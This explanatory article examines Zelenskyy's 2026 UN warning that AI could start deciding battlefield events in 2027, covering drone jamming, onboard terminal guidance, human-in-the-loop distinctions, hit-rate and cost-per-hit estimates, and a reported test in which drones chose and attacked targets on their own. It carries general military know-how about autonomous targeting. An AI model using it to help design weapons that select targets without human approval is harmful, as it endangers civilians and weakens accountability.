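# Zelenskyy's warning that AI could make battlefield decisions in 2027

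## What Zelenskyy said and what it means for AI to decide

Volodymyr Zelenskyy, president of Ukraine since 2019, has led the country through the full-scale invasion that Russia began in February 2022. On Wednesday 23 September 2026, he spoke at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in New York. He warned of a real possibility that from 2027 artificial intelligence, and not only people, would begin to decide what happens on the battlefield. He asked other governments to help slow the development of lethal weapons and said that peace had to come before the world reached that point. Whether he was right depends a great deal on what "decide" means, since a drone that steers itself into a truck and a program that plans an offensive both make decisions of a kind.

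Zelenskyy spoke in English for roughly 25 minutes, according to Meduza's *‘Putin is patient zero. He must be stopped’* (2026). Most of the speech was about Russia, including Ukraine's count of almost 249,000 Russian soldiers killed or badly wounded between January and August, the oil revenue that pays for the war, and the winter ahead. AI was a small part. Meduza's key excerpts omit the AI passage, and the UN's news story, also published as Global Issues' *Zelenskyy urges stronger pressure on Russia* (2026), gives it two sentences near the end.

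The fullest account is ZN.ua's *Зеленський* (2026), which the Ukrainian news site published the same evening. Zelenskyy said the danger from new weapons was as important as the security of energy, infrastructure and food. He said lethal weapons had been developed throughout the war and were already a global threat, but the world was able to slow their development. In the sentence that made the headlines, he said the world needs to do so before the next stage, because there is a real likelihood that as early as next year AI, and not only people, will begin to decide what happens on the battlefield, and that peace must come before that point. ZN.ua printed this sentence in Ukrainian, so the English version here is a translation back and may differ in detail from his own words. He added that nothing in war works today as it did in 2022 except people's courage, and that nobody knows whether courage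 will go on working. He also cited a claim by AI enthusiasts that the technology, which is still mostly digital, will one day start to shape matter, and said it would be better to be at peace when that happens.

Other newsrooms translated the sentence independently, which gives some check on it. The Greek version in Skai.gr's *Ζελένσκι στον ΟΗΕ* (2026) and the French one in *Volodymyr Zelensky a déclaré à l'ONU que la guerre en Ukraine*, an article on the technology site Developpez.com, both keep the qualification that people would still be deciding too. The Ukrainian noun can mean "probability" or "likelihood", whereas the French has a "real possibility", a small difference that matters in a forecast. It is fairer to hold him to the weaker word, "possibility", because he said that something could begin in 2027, not that it would.

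Zelenskyy appealed to world leaders to deliberately slow the development of weapons and technologies meant for striking people, according to *Зеленський* (2026), a same-day report by the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна. A day later, he wrote on Telegram that ending the war would itself slow the development of lethal weapons, according to *Зеленский назвал главную причину для остановки конфликта на Украине* (2026), a report by the Russian site Lenta.ru. So he wants peace before AI starts making battlefield decisions, and he also proposes it as a way to delay that moment.

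Many people outside Ukraine probably learned of the warning in October, through the American public broadcaster NPR. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a report from Kyiv dated 29 October, mentions in one sentence Zelenskyy's warning that AI could "lead decisions" in the fighting as early as 2027. That sentence links to the UN's page on the September debate, so NPR was repeating the same warning five weeks later. NPR's paraphrase is somewhat stronger than the translations of the speech, because "lead" implies that AI is in charge of the decisions, while in the translations it joins people in making them.

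### What changed since 2025

Zelenskyy had raised the same fear before the same assembly on 24 September 2025. In the official English text, the President of Ukraine's *Speech by the President During the General Debate* (2025), he said companies were already working on drones that shoot down other drones. He said it was "only a matter of time – not much" before drones would fight each other, attack critical infrastructure and target people "all by themselves, fully autonomous, and no human involved", apart from the few who control the AI systems. He asked for global rules on the use of AI in weapons, called this as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and warned that in a few years it might already be too late.

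In 2025, Zelenskyy warned that there was "not much" time before drones would pick out and attack people with no human taking part. In 2026, he said "next year", which makes the warning possible to check. But he was less precise about what AI would decide, because "what happens on the battlefield" could cover anything from the last seconds of one drone's flight to the movements of a brigade.

His remedies shifted too. In June 2025, at a conference in Kyiv, he wanted to keep the technology from one country. NV's *Zelenskyy calls for restricting Russia’s access to AI tech* (2025) has him calling for limits on the transfer to Russia of ready-made AI models with military capabilities, and for a new international platform to oversee exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. By September 2025 he was asking for rules that would bind everybody. In 2026 the accounts of the speech dwell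 on slowing weapons down and ending the war first. It would be wrong to call the appeal for peace new, since the 2025 speech also argued that stopping the war, and the arms race with it, would be cheaper than building underground kindergartens later. What he added in 2026 was a point in time by which peace had to arrive. (Whether Ukraine's own weapons programme fits with a plea to slow down is a separate matter.)

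Secretary-General António Guterres had also set a deadline. At a Security Council meeting on AI in September 2025, he called for a legally binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, according to the United Nations summary. He returned to AI when he opened the 2026 debate, the day before Zelenskyy spoke. *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) reports his argument that the central threat is the lack of accountability and oversight around AI, more than the technology itself. States negotiate on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva. Zelenskyy brought to this discussion the perspective of a country where such weapons are already in use, and a much shorter timeline than diplomats usually work to.

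### Drones, jamming and the demand for autonomy

In the first months of the invasion, both armies used small drones mainly to find targets for artillery. Pilots then turned the drones themselves into weapons. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small attack drone whose pilot sees through its camera and flies it into the target, where it explodes. It costs so much less than an armoured vehicle, or even a guided missile, that an army can afford to use one on a single truck or soldier. In 2025 Zelenskyy described the result as "dead zones", strips dozens of kilometres deep in which no vehicle moves, and said that people used to imagine such a thing only after a nuclear strike. He added that simple, mass-produced drones had done this "without AI – yet".

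Larger drones spread the change well beyond the front. Zelenskyy says Ukraine has drones with a range of 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres and has used sea drones to push what remains of Russia's Black Sea fleet into remote bays. In the 2026 speech, he said Russia had launched tens of thousands of attack drones at Ukraine since January, including a jet-powered version of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone. These claims come from a government at war, though nobody seriously disputes that both sides now use drones on an enormous scale.

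The great weakness of an ordinary FPV drone is its radio link, which must steadily carry video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Jamming, meaning radio interference that cuts a drone's link to its pilot or to satellite navigation, breaks the video, the commands or both. This tends to happen on the final approach, because the drone drops low, hills and trees then weaken its signal, and any jammer protecting the target is strongest there. After a drone has flown ten kilometres safely, its pilot can lose the video over the last few hundred metres.

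Engineers have two main ways around this. One is to replace the radio with a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone. This leaves no radio link to jam, but the spool adds weight, the fibre can snag, and its length limits the range. The other is to move some of the pilot's work onto the drone. РБК-Україна's *Рік до війни без людей?* (2026) collects interviews with Ukrainian arms makers and experts about Zelenskyy's warning. One of them, Dmytro Sofyna, who heads the AI research company Winstars.AI, said that a drone depends far less on satellite positioning or a constant channel to its operator when navigation, target recognition and part of the guidance run on board. Small models on cheap chips are enough for this. An expert interviewed in early 2025 for GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* pointed out that most attack drones make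 a one-way trip, so it makes no sense to fit them with anything large or expensive.

A drone needs little autonomy to cope with jamming if the pilot can pick the target while the picture is still good, because it only has to hold its course after the link drops. The pressure to give it more autonomy comes when the link fails before anyone has seen a target. This may happen with a long-range drone, or in a belt of jamming much wider than the distance at which a camera can make out a vehicle. The army then has to either accept that the drone will be wasted or let it look for something to attack by itself. As jammers improve, the second option becomes more tempting, even to commanders with no particular enthusiasm for AI.

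Speed is another reason to automate. Sofyna noted that there are often several stages between spotting a target and acting on it, and that at each one someone has to pass on the information, weigh it and decide. If this takes five minutes, a truck that leaves after two will escape. Sofyna said that reaction time falls several-fold when an algorithm takes over part of the process.

### Who acts at each step of an attack

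An attack can be broken into seven steps, each done by a person or a machine: find an object, identify it, choose it as the target, approve the attack, fly the weapon to it, strike, and assess the result. For example, a drone crew watching a road might find a shape under some trees, identify it as a military truck rather than a farmer's, choose it over a second truck further away, and get approval from whoever has the authority to give it. The crew then flies the drone to the truck, the drone strikes by exploding, and another drone is used to assess whether the truck is burning. With an ordinary FPV drone, people do every step except the strike.

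Target selection means choosing the particular object or person to attack, as distinct from flying the weapon there. People who discuss autonomous weapons classify them by the human's position relative to the "loop" of steps in an attack.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | person or machine | machine | machine |
| Identify | person or machine | machine | machine |
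| Choose | person, or machine as a proposal | machine | machine |
| Approve | person, before every attack | nobody, but a person watches and can stop the attack | nobody, and no person can stop the attack |
| Fly to | person or machine | machine, unless the person steps in | machine |
| Strike | person or machine | machine, unless the person steps in | machine |
| Assess | person or machine | person or machine | person or machine |

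An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. By that definition, a weapon with a human on the loop is already autonomous, since it will attack if the person watching does nothing, whereas one with a human in the loop needs a person to act before it attacks. Even with a human out of the loop, people launch the weapon and normally set the area it searches and the kinds of object it looks for, but they don't decide whether to attack a particular truck or person.

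The table also omits how much control the human has in practice. If a machine finds, identifies and proposes a target, a human is still in the loop as long as a person has to approve it. The value of that approval depends on how long the person has, what they can see, and whether they ever refuse. Because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough checking, a person can be formally in the loop but exercise little control.

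Jamming makes "on the loop" human oversight rather fragile, at least for weapons that fly off on their own. A person needs a working link to stop a bad attack, and a major reason for building these weapons was that links fail. If the link fails, the same drone running the same software has no human able to stop it, so an army's promise to supervise an autonomous drone depends partly on its radios.

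NAUDI, an association of Ukrainian arms makers, told РБК-Україна that in most combat systems the algorithm handles the detection and heavy computing, while a commander or operator makes the final decision to open fire. NAUDI has an interest in saying so, but it doesn't seem to be playing the matter down, since it also said that Zelenskyy's statement reflects a trend already under way. Its executive director, Serhii Honcharov, said that the battlefield can change a great deal within three months, let alone a year.

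### Three readings of the warning

Reporters interpreted Zelenskyy's sentence differently. NPR included it in a story about drones that steer themselves to a target. The French article on Developpez.com described AI making life-or-death decisions. The Ukrainian journalist Лютіков (2026), in *Нам потрібен мир* ("We need peace"), went furthest, describing AI as running combat operations autonomously. These correspond to three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others: that AI guides a weapon to a chosen target, that AI chooses the target, and that AI plans operations.

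If Zelenskyy was warning about terminal guidance, the warning came late, because both armies' drones were using it well before the speech. Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a drone through the last stretch of flight to a target already chosen. NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian units have one such drone, and its maker's staff say that humans select the target. The software can be said to "decide" how to turn and when to dive, but not who or what gets hit. This reading holds up if front-line units on both sides routinely use self-steering drones in 2027, and fails if pilots still fly nearly all attacks by hand or if optical fibre turns out to be the better answer to jamming. Either result would reveal little about the danger Zelenskyy described, because he spoke of a next stage that the world had not reached.

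The reading in which AI chooses the target fits Zelenskyy's words better. A year earlier he had described drones that target people with no human involved, and choosing targets is a natural next step for software that already recognises vehicles. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes AI-guided drones, told NPR that image recognition can let a drone navigate, choose a target or fly to one without a human. He was describing what the technology makes possible, and the step from flying to choosing may depend more on what an army permits than on any new invention.

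This reading would be confirmed if either army repeatedly carried out attacks in 2027 in which onboard software picked the particular vehicle or person and nobody approved the strike. A single case would not show that such attacks had become regular practice, and one has already been reported. ZN.ua's page on the speech carries the headline of a New York Times report about an AI drone that chose its own target and killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

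Good evidence that a drone chose its own target will be hard to get. Video is almost useless, because in its last seconds a drone that a pilot has locked onto a car looks exactly like one that found the car by itself. Stronger evidence would be a recovered onboard computer whose software investigators can read, a flight log showing that the link was dead before the drone selected a target, or a statement from the army that launched it. Such statements need some care, because an army may have reason to boast of autonomy to buyers, deny it to lawyers, or do both.

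Strictly speaking, perhaps nothing that happens in 2027 could count against this reading of Zelenskyy's warning, because he spoke only of a possibility, and something can be possible without happening. Still, it would be reasonable to conclude that 2027 was probably the wrong year if investigators examined a good number of drones from across the year and kept finding that a pilot had made the decision, and if both armies' units still needed a human to approve each attack. The absence of confirmed cases would be much weaker evidence if few drones had been examined.

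The reading in which AI plans operations is closest to the literal wording, since whoever plans an operation decides what happens on the battlefield. Under this reading, software would set objectives, assign drones and soldiers to them, and change the plan as the fight develops. Armies now have decision-support systems, which gather battlefield data and propose targets or actions to a commander. In April 2026 Danylo Tsvok told AP that AI makes it possible to automate parts of the kill chain, the military name for the steps of an attack. For the near term he expected more autonomous interceptors, more ground robots and heavier electronic warfare. He expected a more mature form, in which smart weapons coordinate under a single assessment platform, in three to five years, or roughly 2029 to 2031. Someone promoting Ukraine's prospects would be unlikely to overestimate how long that will take,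 so his estimate is evidence against full machine planning in 2027.

A partial version could arrive earlier, without an announcement. Clear confirmation would be software issuing orders that move units or assign targets without an officer's approval. Records showing that officers accept almost every proposal within seconds would be less clear evidence that the software is doing the planning and that their approval is a formality. If staffs are still rejecting and rewriting a fair share of the software's proposals at the end of 2027, people are still doing the planning.

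## A drone that steers itself to a target chosen by a pilot

Dozens of Ukrainian units fly the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, the self-steering drone at the centre of NPR's story. The Fourth Law makes it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk founded the company in Kyiv in 2023 after years of running a pet-camera business. The company named the drone after Anatoliy Lupynis, a Ukrainian poet whom the Soviet authorities imprisoned. TFL-1 is the guidance module, a small computer that processes the picture from the drone's camera and flies the drone for roughly the last 500 metres. Other manufacturers also fit the module to their own drones, so it matters much more than this one model.

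### Two demonstrations near Kyiv

NPR's reporter watched a company team test the drone in an overgrown field outside Kyiv. A pilot with the call sign Professor took off and flew it with a control stick, like any FPV drone. He selected a target, a dilapidated car that another employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on his video monitor meant that the drone had locked on. He then let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car while the onboard computer kept correcting its course. In combat it would have carried an explosive, but the test drone had none.

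WhoWhatWhy, an American news site, had watched the same company run a similar test in 2025 on an old Lada covered in protective metal nets. The marker on the operator's screen turned from green to red, and the drone took over and dived. Just before impact, the operator took back control to save the car for the next run. So a pilot can still recall a drone after it has locked on, but this operator could do so only because his radio link still worked. The company sells the module for places where the link fails.

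In both demonstrations, the guidance worked on a single car in the open, and the maker chose the place and the target. They provide little evidence of how often it works on a tree-lined road, in smoke, with soldiers shooting at the drone.

### How the software holds a target

The system recognises objects with a neural network, a program that learns from examples what something looks like. The head of the test team, call sign Stab, told NPR that the network uses hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, light armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects. These classes are so broad that "vehicle" covers both an army truck and a farmer's truck.

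Once the pilot picks an object, a tracker finds it in each video frame and the drone turns towards it. If the target moves left in the picture, the drone turns left, and the next frame shows whether it turned far enough. This loop repeats until impact. 24 Канал's *В Україні кодифікували нічний дрон Lupynis із тепловізором та ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the night version, gives a cruising speed of 60 kilometres an hour and a maximum of 120. At those speeds, the last 500 metres take 15 to 30 seconds.

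Many other drones use simpler targeting, similar to a camera's autofocus, according to the Kyiv Independent's July 2025 report *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*. They track the group of pixels that contained the target when the pilot locked on. A truck looks small from 500 metres away but fills the picture as the drone approaches, and by then the tracked pixels may have shifted to a wheel, a shadow or the road behind. Azhnyuk told the newspaper that TFL-1 identifies the specific vehicle, follows its outline and flies into its centre.

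Sofyna noted that small models on cheap chips are enough for this. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, also says that terminal guidance and target locking need little processing power or memory.

After the lock, the drone needs no signal from the pilot, so it no longer matters if a jammer, a hill or the curvature of the earth cuts the link. In May 2026, Azhnyuk said on the Latent Space podcast episode *The Next War Is Already Here. The West Isn't Ready* that many FPV strikes now happen 30 to 40 kilometres away. At that range, a drone 60 to 100 metres up may start to lose its link even without jamming. As it descends, the pilot may see nothing for the last 20 to 60 metres.

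Terminal guidance can't help when the jamming starts before the pilot has found a target. Azhnyuk mentioned jammers that block the pilot's video long before the drone reaches the target area, and drones that get lost on the way. The module's cruise mode partly solves this. It keeps a jammed drone flying along its path until the pilot regains control, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's defence industry.

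Optical fibre solves the same problem over shorter distances, and Azhnyuk's case against it is partly about price. He said that 20 kilometres of fibre adds about three kilograms to a drone. He also said that in early 2026 the price went from about $4 to about $32 a kilometre within a few months, because builders of AI data centres were buying the same fibre. At $32, the fibre for a 20-kilometre flight costs $640, more than many FPV drones cost altogether. The Kyiv Independent put the guidance module at about $70 in 2025. (Azhnyuk sells the module, of course, although he also says that a drone can use both.)

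### How the lock can fail

A tracker can follow only what the camera shows. If a truck drives behind a building or under trees, the software has to estimate where it will come out, and may start following a similar truck that appears first. Smoke, fog and darkness blur the picture. For darkness, the night version carries a thermal camera, which detects heat instead of light. Camouflage breaks up the outline that the network has learned to recognise, and a decoy copies that outline but isn't worth hitting.

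Denys, an engineer at the company, told WhoWhatWhy that the system can tell a truck, a tank and a decoy apart. That may be true of the decoys it has encountered. But if a decoy fools the pilot, he will lock on to it and the tracker will guide the drone to it.

One of the podcast's hosts asked Azhnyuk how he could be sure drones wouldn't attack the wrong thing if fog rolled in. Azhnyuk replied that one could ask the same about mortar fire, which may land half a kilometre from where the crew aimed, and that drones are much more precise. This is a fair point about scatter, but it doesn't really answer the question. A mortar shell that misses still lands somewhere near the point people chose, while a drone whose tracker has switched to the wrong vehicle can hit that vehicle precisely.

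The pilot can correct a bad lock only while the radio link works. 24 Канал's *В Україні кодифікували FPV-дрон "Колібрі 10 Advance" з ШІ-модулем TFL-1* (2026) describes a sister drone, the Kolibri 10 Advance, which The Fourth Law developed with the manufacturer TAF Industries. Its operator can lock on from up to a kilometre away and can move the aiming point or correct the attack until the link goes down.

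### Hit rates and who measured them

InternetUA's *Лупиніс-10 отримав кодифікацію НАТО* (2026) reports The Fourth Law's claim that the night version hits its targets more than 70% of the time. The company also says that terminal guidance makes FPV drones two to four times as effective and adds only 10% to their cost. In 2025 Azhnyuk had claimed that it made them two to three times as effective, in dev.ua's *The founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw said the company's autonomy module increases*. A company release that Litnarovych reported for UNITED24 Media put the improvement at two to five times, for 10 to 20% more cost. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives a combat hit rate of around 80% for the daytime version. The figures are all favourable, but they vary as rounded impressions from different users might, and 24 Канал noted that they rest on the makers' own estimates, with no details of how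 the drones were tested.

There is little independent evidence. The best-known result is from a trial in which all ten launches hit, and it reached English readers through RBC-Ukraine's summary of a report in the French newspaper Le Monde. A soldier who took part said that the module could track a moving target from 400 metres. Army units asked for 30 more modules immediately after the trial, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. A drone that hits 80% of the time would still hit with all ten launches in about one such trial in nine. The request for more modules is perhaps better evidence than the score, since the soldiers had seen the drone fly.

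Azhnyuk announced in September 2025 that Ukraine had codified the drone and the module, which cleared them for military use and state purchase. He said this followed a joint test certificate from the National Defense University, according to Mezha's *Ukrainian developer of AI solutions for FPV drones codified its products*. A certificate shows that a product met a standard, but it doesn't establish how often the drone hits its target in combat.

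The most specific combat figure comes from a user, as relayed by the seller, Azhnyuk. He said on the podcast that a soldier with the call sign Grom had raised his success rate from 20% to 71% with terminal guidance alone, and that the strip in which Grom's crew could destroy almost anything that entered had grown from three kilometres deep to ten.

Whether 71% is a large improvement depends on how well pilots do without the module. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of most FPV units had fallen to between 30% and 50%, and to as little as 10% for new pilots, mainly because of jamming. The Christian Science Monitor carried those figures along with the official's prediction that AI would raise the rate to around 80%. A year later, Azhnyuk told WhoWhatWhy that only about 10% of human-controlled attack drones hit their targets. If that were the normal rate, a module with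 a 70% hit rate would be seven times as effective, well above what his company claims. If the normal rate were 50%, the module would not even double it. The company's claim of a two- to fourfold improvement fits a starting rate of roughly 18% to 35%, which is plausible for ordinary crews under heavy jamming but too low for good crews on a quiet stretch of front.

### What a hit costs

The cost per hit is the price of a drone divided by the share of drones that hit. If the module doubles that share and raises the price by 10%, the cost per hit falls by about 45%. If it quadruples the share for the same price increase, the cost per hit falls by about 73%. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, made a similar calculation with a price increase of 10 to 20% and got savings of roughly 40 to 70%, but warned that the inputs were manufacturer claims, not independent test data.

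The 10% cost increase may be a little low for the cheapest drones. When the manufacturer Vyriy put the module on its own airframe in September 2025, the whole drone cost about $448, so a $70 module would add nearly a fifth to the price of the rest of the drone. This hardly changes the result, because the hit rate affects it much more than the added cost does. Even if the module added 20% to the cost, the factor would be between 1.7 and 3.3.

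The starting hit rate matters far more. Suppose that the module brings every crew to about 70% and adds 10% to the price:

| Hit rate without the module | Drones per hit without it | Drones per hit with it | Cost per hit falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (a new pilot in 2024) | 10 | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| 20% (Grom's crew) | 5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The module helps most with the worst pilots and the most heavily jammed units. An army short of trained pilots would therefore want it badly, even if it helped skilled crews little.

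The sum includes the drone but not the explosive, the crew's time, the training or the reconnaissance drone overhead. It also treats every hit as equal, though Azhnyuk himself pointed out that a drone can hit without exploding, that a target can be damaged without being destroyed, and that a single soldier and a radio mast are very different targets. It assumes that jamming and decoys won't change. A strike on the wrong vehicle also counts as a success if whoever keeps the tally doesn't notice the mistake.

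The night version costs 48,000 hryvnias on the state marketplace, according to 24 Канал, while Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports a price of 20,500 for the daytime version. The fair comparison is with another night drone that lacks the module, since a daytime drone is of little use after dark. Compared with a cheap daytime drone, the night version would need to hit more than twice as often to match the cost per hit.

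Ukrainian units are buying these drones. They can order the Kolibri through state procurement or with points earned for confirmed strikes, so crews that hit more targets can get more drones. In 2025, Vyriy started mass production of its own version, which Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* describes as fire-and-forget. The Fourth Law merged with its sister company Odd Systems, which makes thermal cameras, on 3 December 2026. By then, more than 200 manufacturers had put the two firms' products on hundreds of thousands of drones. Over 70 Ukrainian units used them, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *The Fourth Law та Odd Systems об'єдналися в єдину компанію*.

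Those numbers are a small share of Ukraine's FPV drone production. Azhnyuk put the country's output at about four million FPV drones in 2025 and the public target for 2026 at seven million. Even 900,000 drones would be about 8% of the two years' combined 11 million, and some of them carry only the company's camera and no guidance. Yet DroneXL described terminal guidance as standard practice across Ukraine's FPV fleet by October 2025. Both accounts can be true only if other companies' systems, including simpler ones that follow a group of pixels, account for most of the rest.

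### Which steps the pilot keeps

In a typical attack with the Lupynis, a reconnaissance crew finds a vehicle and gives its location to the FPV pilot, who flies the drone up to 30 kilometres to reach it. The pilot identifies the vehicle on his screen, chooses it as the target, and approves the attack by locking on. The drone then flies the last 500 metres itself and strikes. Afterwards, the reconnaissance crew checks the result, or the pilot's unit sends another FPV drone to look. Because the pilot chooses the target and approves the attack, a human is in the loop and the Lupynis is not an autonomous weapon system.

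The module does change when a human makes the last decision. A pilot who steers by hand can turn away in the final second if a child runs into the road, provided his video still works. With the Lupynis, he can do the same as long as the link holds, but under heavy jamming he can't call off the drone for the 15 to 30 seconds after it locks on. An FPV drone without the module would probably miss or crash in those conditions, sparing anyone who had just walked up to the truck.

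### From locking on to choosing

As Azhnyuk told NPR, the same image recognition could also choose the target. In the field outside Kyiv, the software could already recognise vehicles, and Professor picked one. A programmer could replace his choice with a rule, such as attacking the first tank that appears within a given area. This would be a small technical change, because the camera, the network, the tracker and the steering could all stay the same.

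A recognition mistake matters more when the drone chooses its own target than when a pilot does. Suppose the network takes one harmless vehicle in 200 for a military one. If a pilot chooses the target, this hardly matters, because he and probably a reconnaissance crew have already looked at the vehicle. But a drone that searches a busy road by itself and passes 200 civilian vehicles has about a 63% chance of mistaking at least one for a target. So a network that is good enough for locking on to a target may be nowhere near good enough for choosing one, even though the code that separates the two functions is short.

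The company has published plans to go further, which Azhnyuk describes as five levels of autonomy. Level 1 is terminal guidance. At level 2, which the company launched in 2025 as TFL-2, the drone drops a bomb on a target that the operator has designated, then hands back control for the flight home. Level 3 is autonomous target detection and the decision to engage, or "search and destroy" in the company's roadmap. Target selection passes from the person to the machine in this single step. Levels 4 and 5 add autonomous navigation, then take-off and landing, which make the drone more independent but give it no further decisions about whom to attack.

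It's hard to say how far along the company is. In July 2025 Azhnyuk expected isolated demonstrations of full autonomy by the end of that year, and soon afterwards he told WhoWhatWhy that his company was testing drones that take off, identify targets and pursue them. By May 2026 he said full autonomy was "happening as we speak". He described a soldier who marks an area on a smartphone and sends a drone that finds the enemy there, bombs them, checks the damage and flies back. But the company was much more cautious in written answers to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, saying that AI would not replace operators in the next two to three years and that autonomous systems might carry out certain standardised missions by themselves over five to ten. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a founder talking to investors and engineers has reasons to stress what already works, and routine use by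 ordinary units is much harder to achieve than a working prototype. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS, also describes real progress in partial autonomy, with full autonomy still an aspiration and human oversight critical in decisions to engage.

Azhnyuk argues that a human still makes the decision when a drone is fully autonomous. Someone decides to send the drone, he said, just as someone decides to fire a gun, and nobody stops an artillery shell 500 metres from its target to ask whether to go on. The comparison works well for the Lupynis, whose pilot picks the truck before handing over control. It works less well for a level 3 drone, because a gunner who fires at a crossroads knows where the shell is meant to land, while a soldier who sends a drone into an area doesn't know which vehicle it will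 pick, or whether it will find an ambulance before a tank.

For now, this limit is partly a policy choice. DroneXL reported that Ukraine deliberately has people choose the targets for its long-range drones because those drones spend hours over areas where civilians live.

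## Reported attacks in which the drone chose the target

Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian arms maker who runs the drone company Aero Center, said that fully autonomous drones using his technology had killed Russian soldiers in a combat test two years earlier. He told the British magazine New Scientist about the test at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and the magazine published Matthew Sparkes's article on 10 June 2026. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a short notice about the story, gives the article's date and headline. One of the institute's professors had commented on the story.

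### The test near Bakhmut

The Lithuanian news site Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) retells the interview and reports that an unnamed military unit sent ten quadcopters towards the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for targets and attacked them. The drones were instructed to attack anything they found in the area. "Everything it sees will be killed", he told the magazine, as translated in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Nobody had a video feed or any other link to the drones.

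No recording shows the attacks. The unit couldn't watch them, so it sent piloted drones to look at the area afterwards. These found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to an account quoted by Tom's Hardware, and the unit concluded that the ten drones had destroyed them.

If this account is right, the human was out of the loop.

Kokhanovskyy said that this was a test and never went into wider use. He is not quoted as saying why, but Ukrainian rules may be the reason. People from defence companies at the same event told New Scientist that the authorities currently forbid using AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. Kokhanovskyy said the government was discussing with companies whether to relax those rules. InternetUA, drawing on an Ars Technica article, adds practical reasons for stopping at one test: such an attack needs careful planning and could kill civilians or the army's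 own soldiers.

The result wasn't obviously good enough to justify repeating the attack either. Ten drones hit perhaps three targets, and one drone may have hit all of them if the soldiers were standing by the truck. The other seven or more may have missed, crashed, hit the same truck again or found nothing. They may also have attacked something that the crews who came to look didn't recognise as a target, such as an old wreck. A skilled FPV crew might have done better with ten ordinary drones.

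### One supplier's account

Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that he wasn't at the test. The public evidence is therefore his secondhand account of what an unnamed unit did and what it inferred from pictures taken later.

The date is also a problem. Lrytas places the test during Ukraine's counteroffensive, two years before June 2026. But Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in the summer of 2023, and by mid-2024 the Russians were attacking at Chasiv Yar. He may have meant a local counterattack or misremembered the year. The discrepancy doesn't disprove the account, but anyone checking it against a unit's records would first need to know which summer to search.

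He also stands to benefit from a story about drones that have already killed by themselves, because it helps promote his own work. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants the rules changed and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step.

Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer New Scientist's questions about the test or the current legal position. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions. His statement covers only his pilots in 2026, and another unit could have acted differently in 2024. Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, wrote in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Kyiv had not confirmed the test and was unlikely to, because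 it officially fields no weapons of this kind. The ministry's silence would therefore be expected whether or not the test happened.

Later reports nevertheless stated the claim with more certainty. Two days after the original article, Small Wars Journal wrote that the manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, and it changed "a couple of soldiers" to two. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), called the killings the first confirmed instance of AI systems causing deaths in combat. No new evidence had appeared since the original article. All of these reports rely on the same interview, so they do not independently corroborate the claim.

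Some unit still probably flew a test like this. The technology was feasible in 2024, and Kokhanovskyy had reason not to invent a story that raises an awkward legal question for his main customer. If he were inventing it, he would probably have claimed a bigger result for ten drones than a couple of soldiers and a truck. It is much less certain that the drones killed those particular soldiers.

### Proving that a machine chose

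To prove that an autonomous weapon killed someone, an investigator must show both that the drone caused the death and that software picked the victim. Kokhanovskyy's account is fairly strong evidence that software picked the target, because the drone sent back no picture that a person could have used to choose one. It is weak evidence that the drone caused the death. A mine, a mortar or any of the piloted drones that flew near Bakhmut every day could also have left a dead soldier beside a burnt truck. A picture of the same spot from just before the launch would have removed much of this doubt, but none has been published.

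When a drone's wreck is recovered, it is usually clear what carried out the attack but harder to tell whether a person or the drone chose the target. The wreck of the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 held more evidence than most. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found no antenna, and *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they could read the recognition software on its computer.

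Even a drone with no antenna may not have chosen its own target. A person may have picked the particular object before takeoff, as people do for a cruise missile that flies its whole route without a pilot. The drone chose the target if it was given only a description and a place to search.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the strike | what the drone hit, and when | whether a pilot or the software chose it |
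| An AI computer in the wreck | that the drone could have recognised objects | whether that function was switched on |
| No antenna or fibre | that nobody was steering at the end | whether a person chose the exact target before launch |
| Readable recognition software | which kinds of object it could look for | which object it picked that day, and why |
| The drone's own log | the order of events, including when the link failed | little, if the log is complete and genuine |
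| The unit's launch records | the area, time limit and target types it set | whether the drone kept to them |

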